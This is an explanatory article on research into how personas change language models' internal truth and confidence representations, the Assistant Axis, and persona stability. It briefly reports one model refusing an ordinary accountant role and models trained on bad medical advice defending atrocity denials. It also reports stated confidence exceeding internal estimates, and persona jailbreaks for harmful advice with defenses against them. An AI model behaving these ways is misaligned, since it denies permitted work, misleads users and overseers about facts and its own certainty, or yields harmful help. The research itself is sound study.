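Suppose a user tells a model that it is Charles Darwin and the year is 1882. The model will agree that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, as educated people then believed. Without the persona, the same model will explain that the aether doesn't exist. Asking more questions can't settle whether the model still treats the aether as false while playing Darwin, because it would answer those in character too. Researchers have therefore looked at the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

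### How researchers read and change a model's state

A model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula for reading one property of the text off those numbers. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations *h*, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

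$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They can then apply the probe to new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score, *w · h + b*, depends on how far its activations lie along that direction.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction *v* to the model's activations while it is writing, replacing *h* with *h + αv*, and see whether the output changes. A probe alone shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. A truth probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds or how often people write it. So a high score on a truth probe is evidence about what a model treats as true, but not proof that it believes anything.

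### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes on models playing 15 characters. Ten were historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each character had 120 false statements that people of the time would have believed, such as one about the aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If a persona changed only how the model talks, it should affect the probe scores of both sets equally.

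The researchers gave the character to the model in four ways:

- A system prompt described the person, the period, their way of speaking and the limits of their knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, placed in the prompt, hinted at the identity without naming it.
- Persona fine-tuning, a further round of training that alters the model itself, used 300 answers in character.
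- Open Character Training, a more thorough kind of fine-tuning, taught the model a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then the character's descriptions of itself.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Such training is known to cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects.

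The researchers first checked that the model had taken on the character. With the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 100 percent of the time. Another model rated its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, at 59 out of 100 for being in character. With persona fine-tuning, the figures were 98 percent and 87 out of 100. With 32 biographical facts, they were only 50 percent and 30 out of 100, because the model recognized famous people much more often than obscure ones.

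With the system prompt, false statements that the character would have believed gained 0.86 on the probe's raw scale relative to those the character would have rejected, and this gain appeared for all 15 characters. Taken literally, it multiplies the odds of a statement being true by about 2.4. But the statements' scores stayed on the false side, close to those of the other falsehoods. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the gain was only 0.03 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, and it appeared for only nine of the 15 characters.

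The raw gains are a poor guide to which method changes the model most deeply. Persona fine-tuning had a gain of 0.93 and Open Character Training one of 0.56, although Open Character Training changed the model's behavior far more. Open Character Training also rotated the direction that separates true from false, so a probe built on the original model no longer fitted well. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained new probes for models with altered weights and put the scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

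They also tested how firmly a model held to a false claim. They inserted the claim into the conversation as the model's previous message, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For instance, someone who believes in the aether should assume it exists when reasoning about light. The table gives the results for Llama.

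| Fine-tuning | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover the characters' outdated beliefs. The last row covers other falsehoods, and its shift was measured on denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible. The shift in the middle row is also not quite comparable, because it matches one the study reports elsewhere for the characters' beliefs relative to other falsehoods, at an earlier layer. At the layer used for the misaligned model, that relative shift was 0.20.

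The model fine-tuned on Darwin's answers talked like Darwin nearly all the time but usually gave up his outdated beliefs at the first objection, often while staying in character. Models given a character by lighter methods, including the system prompt, defended such beliefs even less.

The model's modern knowledge evidently still affected what it said in character. Playing the role well could also explain why it backed down as Darwin, since the instructions describe him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, and the real Darwin might have backed down too. But when the character accepted a claim that is also true today, the same fine-tuned models defended it 65 percent of the time. A modest character has no reason to be modest only about the beliefs that later turned out to be wrong.

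Open Character Training changed the models' manner, but on Llama it also lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the character's contemporaries rejected, and the trained models denied modern facts 37.5 points more often than the original model did. Training can therefore move a model partway toward a character's outlook, though the effects on the probe were only about half as large in Qwen.

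The misaligned model's results are harder to interpret. It defended false claims at high rates in every category, even ordinary factual ones where the probe scores had hardly moved, so some of its apparent conviction was a general tendency to stand by its answers. But the amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. Llama trained on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical data, defended her outdated beliefs 3 percent of the time, while the misaligned model defended its falsehoods 46 percent of the time.

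A problem with the probe affects some of the supporting evidence. The researchers built it on plain text but used it on text in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, it still ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time, but between layers 24 and 30 it did no better than chance. The finding that prompting did not lower the scores of truths the character would have rejected comes from layer 30, as does the correlation of 0.21 between a statement's score and whether the model defended it. The main results for prompting come from layer 56 and don't have this problem.

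The study shows that a model can play someone with false beliefs while its own knowledge stays largely intact. This supports role-play compliance as an explanation for what the model says about settled facts. The same may not be true when it assigns grades or chooses investments, since a character's outlook can affect those judgments more. None of the 15 characters in the study had a judgment bias such as overconfidence.

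### A conversation that turned the scores around

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They first told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Its accuracy on basic science questions fell from 99 to 12 percent, and the scores on a truth probe flipped too, so that false answers scored as true. The probe had apparently learned to pick out the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

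The researchers then built a sturdier probe by including opposite-day examples in its training. They replayed conversations in which the model seemed to claim to be conscious, or to call itself a god and speak of the spiritual power of chakras. The probe's scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 78 percent to zero, but it still got 95 percent of the general questions right.

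When two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the scores flipped depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is adapting to a role, since a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every turn. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

This result seems to contradict the Darwin experiments, but here the right answer can depend on who is speaking. If the character is a conscious machine, "yes" is the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", whereas the aether doesn't exist no matter who is speaking. Some of the flipped scores may therefore reflect what is true of the character. That explanation works less well for the chakra conversation. There the model had also apparently defended its odd claims over several turns, which may have committed it to the role more strongly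 than a system prompt that only describes a character who would defend them.

A probe's readings may change when the model plays a character, so researchers have to check that the probe still separates known truths from known falsehoods in that setting, both on general questions and on questions about the character's own concerns. They need the same caution with steering, because Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same direction to the model's activations could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

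### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the difference between a model in its usual role and a model playing someone else, whereas a truth probe measures one property of statements. For each of 275 roles, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions and discarded replies that weren't in character. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies, separately for those where the model played the role fully and those where it played it only partly. Each average is a point in the space of activations.

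They then looked for the direction along which these points differ most. In all three models it ran from characters such as ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, only 3 percent of the range from the edge. To get a measure that would work for any model, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly as the average for the default assistant minus the average over all *N* fully played roles:

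$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{h}_i$$

Steering a model along this direction changes how it role-plays. The researchers tested 50 roles close to the assistant, which models normally play while still presenting themselves as AI. For example, Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models tended to abandon the assigned role too and write in a mystical, theatrical style, so moving a model further from the assistant doesn't always make it play the character better.

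Steering towards the assistant's end made models less likely to follow prompts that assign a villainous persona to get harmful advice. Constant steering can also damage ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler method called activation capping, which intervenes only when the model strays too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* has length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If the position is above the threshold *τ*, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ*. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

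The axis also clarifies the no-persona baseline. Gemma's base model, which has had no post-training, arranges the roles along almost the same directions. Steering base models towards the assistant's end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. Post-training seems to have moved the model into an existing region of helpful professional roles.

Telling a model to be an expert consultant may therefore change it less than telling it to be a fool, because the consultant is close to the assistant persona it starts with. Lu and colleagues mapped personality traits in the same way and found calm and conscientious near the assistant, and bitter and flippant at the far end. This could help explain why GPT-4o mini responded to Chen and colleagues' anxious description but not to their calm one, since it may already have been calm. This is a guess, because nobody has mapped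 GPT-4o mini this way.

A model's position on the axis is little help in predicting its biases. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The position also doesn't show whether role-play works differently inside the model from writing fiction. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a follow-up, breaks activations down into smaller features and finds that some of the features separating the assistant from a storyteller also move the assistant towards a role-play persona. It concludes that the two distinctions may partly share the same mechanisms. If Lampinen and colleagues are right that playing a role changes truth scores far more than writing a story does, the two distinctions can't be identical.

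### Characters that shift during a conversation

Even without a persona prompt, models move along the axis during a conversation. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant when users asked for help with code or writing, but moved away when users made emotional confessions or asked philosophical questions about AI. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Those conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and coding may be less stabilizing over longer periods. *ContextEcho* (2026) judged the replies of 23 leading models in long coding sessions and reports that many drifted from their usual manner, some almost immediately. A single reminder of the intended character largely restored their usual manner.

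A model's traits may shift more when it plays an assigned character than when it plays its default one. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) found directions inside Llama 3.1 8B for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and scored the model on each just before it replied. When they sent messages designed to bring out each trait or its opposite, the scores changed by 0.25 on average with a role-play persona and by 0.23 with an ordinary assistant persona. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025) but small.

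The study is also weak evidence about role-play in general, because it compared only one prompt of each kind. Its role-play prompt told the model to be bold and independent and to play any character the user might propose, which comes close to telling it to change. A fixed character such as Darwin or an anxious judge might be much steadier. The scores measure how the model's state responds to messages during one conversation, not whether repeated runs of the same prompt agree.

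People found the role-play persona harder to read. The 246 participants each chatted with both personas, and their estimates of the model's traits were further from the internal scores for the role-play persona, both before and after the conversation. But Karny and colleagues treat the internal scores as the correct answers, so they marked one participant wrong for calling a chatbot empathetic even though its replies were kind and supportive. Someone judging the chatbot by its replies might reasonably agree with the participant.

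### Training on a character's reactions

Fine-tuning on Darwin's answers barely changed what the model treated as true about the world, but *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* reports that fine-tuning on someone's reactions to daily life can change how a model treats its own abilities. The study is based on psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

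The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. They trained ten models on about 343 reactions expressing one belief at a time. Then they gave each model a questionnaire with 96 other situations and six possible responses to each, one per belief. Before training, the models chose the response matching a given belief 17 percent of the time on average. After training, they chose the response matching the belief they were trained on 14 to 24 percentage points more often, although the training had not included these kinds of question. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect.

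The belief also affected whether models answered factual questions they could get right. Researchers gave multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option to models trained as incapable or capable. On questions that both versions answered correctly without that option, the incapable version of Llama 3.1 8B gave it a probability of about 10 percent and the capable version about 3 percent. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were 20 and 4 percent. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 reactions used to train the incapable version, so the model is very unlikely to have copied it from them.

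This is among the best evidence that a character can affect a model's judgment in the direction people expect, even when the model isn't told to judge that way. The character came from training, though, and the researchers also tested whether describing the same belief in a prompt would have as much effect. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the incapable version was than the capable one to choose "I don't know" and to give up on hard problems.

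| Model | "I don't know": training | "I don't know": persona prompt | Giving up: training | Giving up: persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.8 | +2.5 | +13.0 | +30.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | +15.8 | +0.7 | +20.9 | +15.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +11.9 | +13.4 | +10.0 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +4.8 | +8.3 | +10.5 | +27.2 |

Prompting often worked at least as well as training, but it hardly affected how often Qwen3 8B declined to answer. The persona descriptions also named some of the habits that the questionnaire measures, and a further analysis suggests that this overlap matters. When the researchers controlled for how closely the responses resembled typical expressions of the belief, the prompted model no longer preferred the matching responses, but the trained model still did. The prompted models may have been choosing answers that sounded right for the character, while the trained models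 may have learned something more general.

A steering experiment supports that reading. Using only 12 questions of the kind covered in training, the researchers measured how training had changed the model's activations, then added that change to a model that had not had this training. This reproduced 30 to 60 percent of the shift on other kinds of question. The trained belief also carried over to other roles. When the system prompt told the model to be a helpful assistant, or when there was no system prompt, 44 to 88 percent of the shift remained.

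The fall in stated confidence was less specific, because a belief in being worthless lowered confidence about as much as a belief in being incapable, or more. A generally gloomy character may be enough to lower it. The study defines a belief by its effects on responses and did not use a truth probe. Its results are therefore compatible with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding, since a model can represent an answer as correct and still, in character, decline to give it.

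### Probing confidence

No one appears to have probed a model's internal confidence while it plays an overconfident character. Several studies from 2026 offer methods for doing this, but they didn't give the models personas.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations to predict whether its forecasts would turn out right. The probe's calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93 percent confidence, it was right only 70 percent of the time. Its activations thus contained a better estimate than the one it reported. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) steers stated confidence and token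 probability separately in Gemma 4 31B, using a different direction for each.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a persona experiment. Adding approval, criticism or even irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the model's stated confidence, and approval raised it most. Stated confidence also became less closely related to token probability. An overconfident persona could plausibly have the same effect, raising stated confidence without changing the model's estimate of its own accuracy. However, the study varied the tone of the prompt rather than assigning the model a character, and it did not use a probe.

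Researchers could add a probe and a no-persona baseline to the quiz experiment with the lucky and unlucky traders, then compare the probe's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right with the confidence the model states. They would have to train the probe on answers given in other roles as well as the default one, or it might fail as the opposite-day probe did. If the lucky trader's stated confidence rose and the probe's estimate didn't, that would be good evidence of role-play compliance. If both rose on the same wrong answers, the persona would have affected the model's own assessment of its answers, provided the probe could still tell right answers from wrong ones while the model was playing the trader.

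## Whether the shifts show an unstable judgment

Comparing a trader's stated confidence with a probe's estimate makes sense only if the model has its own assessment for the character to hide or replace. The rival explanation, instability, is that the model has no such assessment. On this view, a model told to be anxious has no usual judgment to set aside, because what looked like one was only the result of a different prompt.

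Researchers call models unstable for at least three different reasons:

- **Random variation.** The model gives different verdicts when someone runs exactly the same prompt again.
- **Sensitivity to irrelevant details.** The verdict changes when someone reorders the questions or labels the options a to e instead of 1 to 5.
- **No default judgment.** Without a persona, the model has no verdict to return to, because each ordinary way of asking produces a different one.

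A model's answers can vary across repeats of the same prompt without varying across wordings, or the reverse. If the randomness in its word choice is turned off, a model will usually repeat its answer to the same prompt, but it may still change that answer when the options get new labels. Another model's answers may vary widely from run to run but have the same average however the question is worded, so it has a default judgment even though its individual answers often differ from it.

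### Telling a shift from noise

Suppose two models each grade the same essay out of 100, five times while playing an anxious grader and five times while playing a calm one. The figures are invented.

| | Anxious grader | Calm grader | Difference in means | Typical spread within a persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61, 64, 62, 65, 63 | 69, 71, 70, 73, 72 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Model B | 50, 78, 61, 70, 56 | 82, 60, 75, 57, 81 | 8 | 11.5 |

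Both models grade 8 points higher with the calm persona. That difference is five times the spread (the standard deviation of repeated runs) in model A and 0.7 times the spread in model B. With five runs per persona, the standard error of the difference is the spread times √(2/5), or 1.0 point for A and 7.2 for B. A's shift is therefore eight standard errors and almost certainly real, while B's is 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

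With many personas, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between personas:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The variance of the two persona means is 32 in both models, but part of that is noise left over after averaging, equal to the within-persona variance divided by five. The within-persona variance is 2.5 for A and 131.25 for B, so subtracting the noise leaves 31.5 for A and 5.75 for B. Dividing each remainder by the sum of itself and the within-persona variance gives a correlation of 0.93 for A and 0.04 for B.

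Neither calculation would detect sensitivity to irrelevant details of the prompt's wording. If model A's anxious grader gave about 72 whenever the prompt said "worried" instead of "anxious", rerunning the original prompt would not reveal the difference.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured random variation in GPT-5 mini. They gave it the profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents and asked it each of 15 attitude questions three times. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.65 for interest in politics to 0.95 for feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change. All three answers were identical in 58 percent of cases.

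AI judges can be less reliable. In 61 percent of cases in *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a test of chatbot answers gave the same judgment three times. That is about as often as GPT-5 mini repeated itself, but the judge scored 0.56 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, below the usual standard of 0.8.

### Reordering the questionnaire

The best-known evidence of sensitivity to irrelevant details comes from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models a Big Five questionnaire and a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism, shuffling the questions into 250 different orders. They switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so the variation came almost entirely from the order. The models answered one question at a time with their earlier answers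 still in view, so reordering also changed the conversation leading up to each question.

Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. Variation of that size is a real fault in a measuring instrument, but it is hardly a change of personality. Tosato and colleagues warn that rare answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behavior. At 0.3, three standard deviations is still less than one point, though a model's answers to a few questions could vary much more than the average.

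Measures that should make a model's answers more consistent didn't always do so. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the model's context greatly increased variation in the answers of models below 50 billion parameters, but reduced it in the four larger ones. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model made no difference. The Buddhist monk persona gave more consistent answers than the plain assistant, and the persona with schizophrenia gave less consistent ones.

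Reasoning before answering also made the models' answers vary more, although in most cases it raised their confidence in each answer. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models produce a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. They had to turn the randomness back on for this comparison because reasoning models work poorly without it, so part of the increase may come from chance differences that accumulate over a longer text.

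Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that reasoning helped some models on a different test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. As a version becomes more desirable, a model should choose it at least as often. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 percent of these series without reasoning and 59 percent with it, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model rose from 25 to 58 percent. GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning, falling from 80 to 71 percent.

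The two results are compatible, because reasoning may make a model's choices more consistent with each other within one run and still lead to different answers in another. The pass rate also needs careful interpretation, since a single small dip fails a series, while a model that rejects all seven versions passes with a flat line. Still, when Ajayi and colleagues had the models compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one 97 percent of the time. They recognized which version was better but often failed to apply that order when the alternative was something else.

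### How much the persona explains

If irrelevant details of the prompt affect the answers more than the persona does, a difference between an expert and a layman could come from those details. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 small models in *The Unsampled Truth*. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the questions and the answer labels. For most models and most questions, the irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation in the answers than the choice of persona did. Changing the instructions and labels mattered more than paraphrasing the persona or the question.

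*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Seven larger models played a person with few, moderate or strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Each character was described in three different wordings, with 50 runs of each. The character explained 92.3 percent of the variance in the scores, the wording 0.5 percent, the choice of model 0.3 percent, and everything else 6.8 percent.

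Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of personas. On a scale from 0 to 36, the three ADHD characters averaged about 1, 19 and 29, a range wide enough to make every other influence look small. Schwager and colleagues used everyday profiles and acknowledge that these may contain little information about the traits they measured. A percentage of variance therefore depends on the experiment as much as on the model. The same model will look more stable when the personas differ widely than when they are similar.

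The 0.5 percent for wording also understates its effect. The moderate character scored 15.1 when the prompt gave its symptoms as numerical ratings and 21.1 when it described them in words. The character with strong symptoms shifted the other way, from 30.1 with ratings to 28.2 with words. The statistical model in *Stable Personas* assigns each wording one effect for all characters, so these opposite shifts partly cancel and the rest of the variation counts as unexplained.

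Models can also answer a questionnaire by repeating the prompt, as in Han and colleagues' experiment. Their behavior may depend less on the persona than their questionnaire answers do. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) had different models write comments on posts. With four models included, the choice of model explained 32 percent of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 6 percent.

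A persona that starts out strong may fade during a conversation. Over 18 turns, the character with strong ADHD symptoms hardly changed its questionnaire answers, but AI raters who read what it said lowered their ratings by 3.5 points between the sixth turn and the last. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), by contrast, most models' reported symptoms worsened within a conversation, even though many of the simulated patients' questionnaire answers were identical in all 50 separate conversations. A test that repeated only the opening of a conversation would miss both changes.

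### Traits nobody asked for

A persona can also shift a judgment through a trait that isn't in its description. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas defined by mood, occupation, Big Five traits or politics. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted, and GPT-4o judged which traits each text expressed. In Qwen 2.5's results, every occupation except the economist came across as extraverted. Sad personas seemed more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and personas on the economic right seemed less agreeable than those on the left.

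One economist among six occupations is weak evidence of a stereotype, but any experiment that varies a persona's occupation may also vary its personality. Comparing an economist's confidence with a teacher's, for example, may also mean comparing an introvert with an extravert. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, a study of simulated populations, one model even refused to play an accountant, partly because being neurotic and disagreeable "might not align with a stable accounting career".

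To measure consistency, Reusens and colleagues used entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{entropy} = -\frac{\sum_{x} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

*P(x)* is the share of replies that express option *x*, and |*X*| is the number of options. If a character told to be happy seems happy in every reply, the entropy is 0. If it seems sad in one reply out of ten, the entropy is 0.47, and if it seems sad in half of them, the entropy is 1. The table shows how consistently three of the models expressed the assigned trait, averaged over all tasks.

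| Model | Happy or sad | Occupation | Big Five | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Of the assigned traits, mood was the easiest for models to maintain and politics the hardest. Models also had trouble staying disagreeable or careless. They were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts. In chats, they expressed their assigned traits no more consistently than traits they had not been assigned.

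The last result sounds worse than it is, because the measure counts neutral replies as inconsistent. A socialist character that discusses its favorite music without mentioning politics is scored as inconsistent, though most real socialists would do the same.

When neither the prompt nor a stereotype suggested otherwise, the models tended to be happy, conscientious, agreeable and open. This is evidence that they have a default manner, but it doesn't establish that they have a default verdict on an essay or an investment.

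### Characters that collapse into one another

A population of simulated people can also fail by varying too little. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 characters to play, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, hobbies and medical history. They use the term "persona collapse" for when characters who should differ behave alike. In an extreme case, CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, used only 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point personality questionnaire, and 84 percent of its answers were 3.

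The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans. Coverage, the share of these people who had a simulated character reasonably close to them, ranged from 6 to 80 percent across the eight models. Because coverage alone can mislead, they also estimated how many independent ways the answers varied around a typical point. People scored 14.4, and seven of the models scored between 4.6 and 7.3. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3 but had the lowest coverage, 6 percent, so much of the variety among its characters was unlike the variety among people.

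Every model whose characters kept nearly the right order on the assigned traits also exaggerated the differences between them, so following the descriptions closely did not make the population more human. In Qwen3 32B, characters assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". Assigning extremes accounts for some of the exaggeration, as it did with GPT-4's good and evil characters, but a difference of 13.7 leaves almost no overlap between the two groups.

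Xiao and colleagues tested for noise directly in free writing by having each character introduce itself three times. They calculated the intraclass correlation for features such as length and emotional vocabulary. It was 0.51 for Qwen3 4B, whose consistency came partly from a template, and 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her. This means that 83 percent of the variation in the MiniMax model was between introductions by the same character.

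Collapse is ambiguous evidence about judgment. On moral dilemmas, a character's politics explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's ratings, and Qwen3 4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 characters in 17 of 131 dilemmas. The model may have stopped using the character description, or it may have had a stable judgment that the character didn't change. The prompt also told every character to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", so models that gave politics little weight may just have been following instructions.

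### The case that there is no default

The strongest evidence for instability comes from an experiment without personas. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models made each choice either in reply to the bare question or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the kind of text significantly changed the preferences in 37 percent of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10 percent, and changing the amount of randomness did so in 5 percent, about what chance would produce.

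Compared with their own averages, all five models favored richer countries when answering the bare question and poorer ones when writing a video blog, so the bare question was not neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the kind of text and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so more capable models still have this weakness. Trhlik and colleagues also estimated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, such as money for a life saved. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was about two and a half times the lowest.

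Together with Lu and colleagues' finding that the assistant is one character among many, this makes a serious case that a model has no judgment until a prompt supplies a point of view. If even the form of the text changes the preference, the no-persona baseline is just the preference the model shows when asked a bare question. An expert persona would then have no underlying judgment to distort.

Defenders of role-play can reply that the shifts are too orderly for an unstable system. Random variation would not make a model surer when it plays an expert and less sure when it plays a layman, or make the same character give the same answer in most reruns. Reliably turning a description into a fitting answer is a skill. The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes also changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. And writing a video blog in the user's voice is itself partly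 role-play. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

This reply rules out random variation as a general explanation, but not the possibility that models have no default judgment. A model without one could still play every persona perfectly. Stronger evidence of a default would be similar answers when a model is asked in several ordinary ways without a persona. *Stable Personas* suggests that models differ in this respect. With no character assigned, questionnaire scores across all seven models had a standard deviation of 4.5, more than under any character, but this figure combines models that may each have a different default. The standard deviation was 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and 6.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. The topic also matters. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, preferences changed more often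 on matters of taste than on factual questions, though changes on factual questions were far from rare.

### A good actor and a poor judge

Suppose the pass mark for the essay in the invented example is 67. Model A fails the essay every time as the anxious grader and passes it every time as the calm one. Model A is excellent at role-play, because its two characters are distinct and consistent, but it is useless as a judge near the pass mark, because the result depends entirely on a description that has nothing to do with the essay. The variance between personas that gave model A its intraclass correlation of 0.93 is desirable in role-play but is error in grading.

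Suchecki and Florès also found that models' answers were consistent but inaccurate when compared with those of real people. In their main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each played 14,000 Europeans, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those the same people had given. The profile explained about 70 percent of the variation in the models' answers and 19 percent of the variation in people's. Some of that gap is expected, because the profile is the only information a model has about the person. But the profiles also moved the models' answers too far, producing 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance as in people's answers when measured on a common scale.

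Although the models answered consistently, their answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the individuals they were playing. A statistical model that used the same profiles, but was trained on other people's real answers, reached 0.44. Suchecki and Florès argue that the language models apply a simple rule to a few cues. On whether children should learn obedience, for instance, how much the person valued following rules accounted for two thirds of the variation in GPT-5 mini's answers that the profile explained. Such a simple rule gives consistent answers, including consistently wrong ones for people who don't fit it.

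A judge can be consistently wrong without a persona too. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models to estimate a quantity and tells them that the estimate determines whether a donation goes to a good or a bad cause. A model that always skews its estimate towards the good cause has stable values but gives biased estimates. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests AI judges first for consistency across prompts and only then for agreement with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also scores the two separately.

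Developers often run a judge several times and average the grades. Averaging would help model B, whose errors are mostly random, but a thousand runs of model A's anxious grader would still average about 63. To find that error, developers would have to change the persona or compare the grades with human grades.
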